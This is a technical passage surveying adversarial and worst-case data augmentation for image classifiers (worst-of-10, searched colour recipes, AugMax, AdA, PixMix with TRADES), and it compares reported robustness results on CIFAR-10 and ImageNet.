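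The extra draws give rare failures more weight. In the earlier example, where the harmful band covers 0.1% of hues, fixing the band lowers the training loss by only 0.0029 under plain augmentation. With ten draws, at least one lands in the band about 1% of the time, and fixing the band lowers the loss by 0.029, which is ten times as much but still small. If the band covers 10% of hues, ten draws raise the chance of hitting it from 10% to 65%.

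Engstrom and colleagues compared the two methods on rotations and shifts, using k = 10. "Grid" is accuracy when the attacker picks the worst of 775 positions for each picture.

| Dataset | Clean, random | Clean, worst of 10 | Grid, random | Grid, worst of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 99.5% | 95.8% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 91.3% | 58.9% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | 66.0% | 76.1% | 32.9% | 52.8% |

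On ImageNet, worst-of-10 training avoids the ten-point loss of clean accuracy that random augmentation causes. This is surprising, since harder training pictures usually lower clean accuracy, and the paper doesn't explain it. Better clean accuracy accounts for only part of the gain on the grid, because the share of correctly labelled clean pictures that the network still labels correctly across the whole grid also rises, from 50% to 69%. Combining worst-of-10 training with a majority vote over random positions at test time gives 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

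Training takes about six times as long, because each update needs ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each. Engstrom and colleagues didn't try the method on colour, but hue looks like a good candidate, because ten hues spaced evenly round the colour wheel always include one within 18 degrees of the worst hue. Ten random draws would be hardly better than one for an attack like ReColorAdv, which has 49,152 settings.

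### Searching for one harmful recipe

With a few settings more than hue alone, a search can beat independent draws. Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, looked for the recipe of colour changes that does most harm to a whole set of pictures. A recipe T is a sequence of operations, each at a fixed strength. Their menu has 211 entries:

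- 20 strengths each of autocontrast, sharpness, brightness, saturation, contrast and solarising
- 30 strengths each of a boost to red, green or blue
- conversion to greyscale

Three operations in a row allow 9.4 million recipes, and five allow about 420 billion. The search minimises accuracy over n pictures:

$$\min_{T}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{f(T(x_i))=y_i\}$$

Every picture gets the same recipe, so this attacker is weaker than one who recolours each picture separately.

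Volpi and Murino used two searches that don't need gradients. Random search tries many recipes and keeps the most harmful. Evolutionary search maintains ten recipes, favours the more harmful ones as parents, joins the start of one parent to the end of another, and replaces each operation with a random one 10% of the time. A face detector found 87.8% of faces in unaltered pictures. Random search over 15,000 five-step recipes lowered that rate to 51.6%, and six runs of evolutionary search, with about 1,000 recipes per run, lowered it to 17.4%.

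The training method builds up a list of harmful recipes:

1. Start with a list whose only entry leaves the picture unchanged.
2. Train for a while, giving each picture a random recipe from the list.
3. Search for the recipe that does most harm to the current model, and add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then finish training on the full list.

Old recipes stay on the list, so the model continues to train on them. On CIFAR-10, Volpi and Murino added 100 recipes of five operations each, leaving out solarising and greyscale. They then ran new searches against the trained networks. The figures are averages over three training runs.

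| Training | Clean | Worst recipe from random search | Worst recipe from evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 72.4% | 56.5% |
| Random recipes | 94.4% | 89.9% | 86.2% |
| Recipes from random search | 95.0% | 90.4% | 86.7% |
| Recipes from evolutionary search | 94.6% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

Random recipes alone provide about 85% of the improvement in the last column. Choosing recipes by random search adds half a point, which is too small to distinguish from variation between runs, since the three runs have a standard deviation of five points. Evolutionary search adds five points and gives much more consistent results. Searching helped less on a street-scene task in which the network labels every pixel. Accuracy under the worst recipe there was 31.1% with standard training, 81.1% with random recipes and 82.2% with recipes found by evolutionary search.

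Few augmentation papers report results on searched colour changes, as this one does. But the attacker chose from the same set of transformations as the training program and had to apply one combination to all the pictures.

Volpi and Murino also ran Hosseini and Poovendran's attack, but only on MNIST. This attack does choose colours for each picture. Under it, the standard network kept 97.9% accuracy and the network trained with evolutionary search kept 97.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs. MNIST digits are white on black and just as easy to read when tinted, so the attack had little chance of causing errors.

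### AugMax: searching for the worst mixture

AugMix draws both its operations and its mixing weights at random. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, kept the random operations but let gradients choose the weights:

$$\max_{m,\,w}\; L\Big(\theta,\; m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x),\; y\Big)$$

The program takes ten gradient steps on m and w, or five on ImageNet. It then trains the model on the original picture and the hard mixture with equal weight, and adds a consistency term like AugMix's to the loss.

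For colour, AugMax's search helps mainly because it can undo the dilution caused by AugMix's random weights. If one chain turns a red truck teal, random weights usually dilute the teal, but AugMax can put nearly all the weight on that chain if teal raises the loss most. It can't produce a colour outside the range spanned by the original image and the chains' outputs, and many hues rarely appear because AugMix has no hue shift.

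On CIFAR-10, replacing AugMix with AugMax raised the accuracy of a ResNeXt-29 (a relative of ResNet) on randomly corrupted pictures from 89.1% to 92.1%. On ImageNet, the same change raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted pictures only from 34.6% to 35.0%, and its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 68.1% to 67.6%.

Some of AugMax's gain comes from a change to the network. Wang and colleagues added a layer that keeps separate statistics for clean and hard pictures and normalises some features picture by picture. On a Wide ResNet, AugMix reached 89.0% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures without this layer and 89.7% with it, while AugMax with the layer reached 90.7%. The search accounts for only about one point of the 1.7-point improvement. Training on ImageNet with AugMax takes about 1.5 times as long as with AugMix, whereas ordinary adversarial training takes about ten times as long.

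Searching over more settings made things worse. Wang and colleagues tried two stronger versions on CIFAR-100, which they call AdvMix and AdvMax:

| Training | What the search chooses | Clean | Randomly corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No augmentation beyond flips and shifts | 78.0% | 48.5% |
| AugMix | Nothing | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| AugMax | Mixing weights | 78.5% | 64.0% |
| AdvMix | Strength of each operation | 72.4% | 56.9% |
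| AdvMax | Strengths and mixing weights | 56.6% | 38.7% |

AdvMax does worse than standard training on both kinds of picture. Wang and colleagues conclude that training needs variety as well as difficulty, because a full search keeps returning to similar hard cases. That conclusion is fair for random corruptions, but the comparison doesn't include an attacker who searches over the same strengths. It may not hold against such an attacker, because L-infinity adversarial training also does badly on random distortions but does well on optimised ones.

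The only worst-case test of AugMax uses rotations and shifts. When an attacker picked the worst of ten random positions for each CIFAR-10 picture, ResNeXt-29 kept 30.3% accuracy with standard training, 54.3% with AugMix and 63.2% with AugMax. AugMax's lead over AugMix is nine points here and three on random corruptions, so searching during training seems to help more when the test also involves a search. However, all the AugMix and AugMax models were trained on rotations and shifts, and the main experiments include no recolouring attack.

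### AdA: searching through another network's weights

DeepAugment makes new training pictures by randomly damaging the weights of an image-to-image network. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, replaced the random damage with a gradient search, and called the result AdversarialAugment (AdA). With c for the image-to-image network and φ for its weights, the objective is

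$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_{2,\phi}\le\nu} L\big(\theta,\,c_{\phi+\delta}(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The norm measures the change in each layer relative to that layer's size, so with ν = 0.015 each layer can change by up to 1.5%. A second check scales back any change that leaves the picture too different from the original.

AdA's pictures show both local and overall colour shifts, so the search covers some recolouring. But it leaves gaps. When Calian and colleagues tried to imitate the standard corruptions with two of their image-to-image networks, EDSR and CAE, both did poorly on brightness.

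The table shows CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-50 models. AdA uses EDSR here, and the attack may change each colour value by at most 2 out of 255.

| Training | Clean | Randomly corrupted | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.2% | 70.6% | 0.5% |
| AugMix | 96.1% | 87.7% | 7.2% |
| DeepAugment | 92.6% | 88.1% | 23.6% |
| AdA | 93.4% | 84.5% | 41.1% |
| AdA and AugMix | 96.2% | 90.6% | 35.1% |
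| AdA and DeepAugment | 91.2% | 87.6% | 56.3% |
| All three | 94.9% | 92.2% | 50.0% |
| L-infinity adversarial training | 86.1% | 76.4% | 78.2% |

DeepAugment does better than AdA on random corruptions but worse under attack. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching, because DeepAugment uses two image-to-image networks and a wide range of hand-designed damage. Still, one would expect this pattern if random draws mainly improve average performance and searched draws mainly improve worst-case performance. Adding AugMix to AdA gains six points on corrupted images and loses six under attack, which fits the same pattern.

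On ImageNet, with pictures reduced to 128 × 128 pixels, AdA with four image-to-image networks lowered the mCE of a model trained with AugMix and DeepAugment from 70.1 to 62.9, but clean accuracy fell from 71.6% to 69.3%. AdA also takes more compute than DeepAugment because its search needs several backward passes through the image-to-image network for every picture, whereas DeepAugment can prepare its pictures in advance.

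Calian and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, simplified versions of both methods would reach the lowest possible error, as long as the training distortions cover all those in the test and never change the correct label. The practical advantage of a search must therefore come from limits on data and training. Their main tests cover random corruptions and Lp attacks, so AdA's resistance to an optimised recolouring is unknown.

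### PixMix inside adversarial training

The alternative is to leave the augmentation random and add it to ordinary adversarial training. In the simplest version, the program applies a random alteration T to the picture and then searches for the worst small pixel change on top of it:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,T(x)+\delta,\,y)\big]\Big]$$

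The attack searches over δ but not over T, so large colour changes remain an average.

Kaufmann and colleagues combined PixMix with the L-infinity method TRADES on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| L-infinity, 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| L-infinity, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |

PixMix improves both columns at both limits. Adding it at 4/255 works better than raising the limit to 8/255. PixMix alone reaches a UA2 of only 15.0%, so most of the protection comes from adversarial training.

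Adding generated pictures to the training data can help more than altering existing ones. Kaufmann and colleagues also trained on 50 million CIFAR-like pictures from a diffusion model, which generates images. At 4/255, this gave 92.4% clean accuracy and a UA2 of 51.5%, both higher than with the PixMix combination. L2 training on the same pictures gave 95.2% clean accuracy and a UA2 of 51.2%. The main comparison doesn't include a model that uses both the generated pictures and PixMix.

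Another of their experiments uses a network that learns to produce harmful noise for several Lp attacks at once. They report that it raises UA2 from 21.4% for the best Lp-trained baseline to 51.1%. That baseline is oddly weak, since L2 training without extra pictures reaches 45.8% elsewhere in the paper. The gain over that L2-trained model is about five points.

None of this tests plain recolouring. Part of the gain may come from PixMix's overlaid patterns resembling attacks such as Gabor, Snow and Wood, and that part wouldn't carry over to a hue shift.

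### AugMix and colour jitter inside adversarial training

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, tested colour changes more directly, but against a different attack. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, then attacked it within the same limit using AutoAttack and another strong attack. The baseline augmentation only shifts and mirrors the pictures. The last column shows results when training also used 500,000 extra pictures labelled by another classifier.

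| Augmentation | Clean | L-infinity attack | L-infinity attack, with extra pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.9% | 50.8% | 58.4% |
| AutoAugment | 86.2% | 50.4% | 56.6% |
| RandAugment | 85.0% | 47.4% | 52.5% |
| AugMix | 82.1% | 50.1% | 56.6% |
| Greyscale for 20% of pictures | 84.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% |
| Greyscale and colour jitter, strength 0.2 | 83.8% | 51.1% | 58.4% |
| Greyscale and colour jitter, strength 0.5 | 83.4% | 49.5% | 57.2% |

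AugMix lowers accuracy under attack by 0.7 points without the extra pictures and 1.8 points with them. Mild jitter makes almost no difference. Strong jitter lowers accuracy by 1.3 points compared with the baseline. Gowal and colleagues report a loss of 2.0 points, but they measure it from the greyscale-only model.

Ten baseline models had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so the larger losses are probably real. The gain from greyscale is less certain because it shrinks to 0.3 points with the extra pictures. Gowal and colleagues used the default settings of AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix, and note that further tuning might help. Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) also found that three colour operations (Invert, Posterize and Solarize) hurt L-infinity accuracy.

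The extra pictures add 7.6 points to the baseline, far more than any augmentation in the table. A better search during training also matters more than the choice of augmentation. The model kept 33.5% accuracy under the final attack when trained with one gradient step per picture, 50.8% with ten steps and 51.3% with sixteen.

### Why both results can hold

PixMix's gain and AugMix's loss come from different tests. Kaufmann and colleagues tested models against attacks they had not seen in training, while Gowal and colleagues tested models against the attack they had trained on.

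An L-infinity attacker starts from an ordinary test picture and changes each colour value by at most 8 levels, so a red truck stays red. Adversarial training on trucks recoloured teal therefore uses some of the network's capacity on pictures that this attacker never produces. Attacks outside the L-infinity limit can change a picture much more, so training on heavily altered pictures may help against them.

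This explanation is plausible but untested. The PixMix comparison doesn't report L-infinity accuracy, and Gowal and colleagues don't report accuracy under unforeseen attacks. PixMix also differs from AugMix and colour jitter, and TRADES differs from the plain adversarial training that Gowal and colleagues used.

Wang and colleagues found that adding AugMix to L-infinity adversarial training on CIFAR-100 raised accuracy on random corruptions by several points. AugMix without adversarial training did much better, at 62.7%.

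| Added to L-infinity training | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixMix, 4/255 | Eight unforeseen attacks, CIFAR-10 | 37.3% | 45.1% |
| PixMix, 8/255 | Eight unforeseen attacks, CIFAR-10 | 41.4% | 47.4% |
| AugMix | Random corruptions, CIFAR-100 | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| AugMix | The L-infinity attack used in training, CIFAR-10 | 50.8% | 50.1% |
| Greyscale and strong colour jitter | The L-infinity attack used in training, CIFAR-10 | 50.8% | 49.5% |

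A recolouring attack also lies outside the L-infinity limit, so adding random colour changes to adversarial training could help against it even if they slightly lower L-infinity accuracy. Hsiung and colleagues' mixed results are consistent with this. Random colour changes and rotations greatly helped one of their two networks against an optimised version of the same changes, but training on the optimised changes worked better.

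None of these experiments tried worst-of-k training, a compromise that needs less computation. The program could draw ten recolourings of each picture, keep the one with the highest loss and run the usual L-infinity attack on it. Adversarial training with ten attack steps already needs about 22 forward and backward passes per picture, so ten more forward passes would increase the computation by a little under half.
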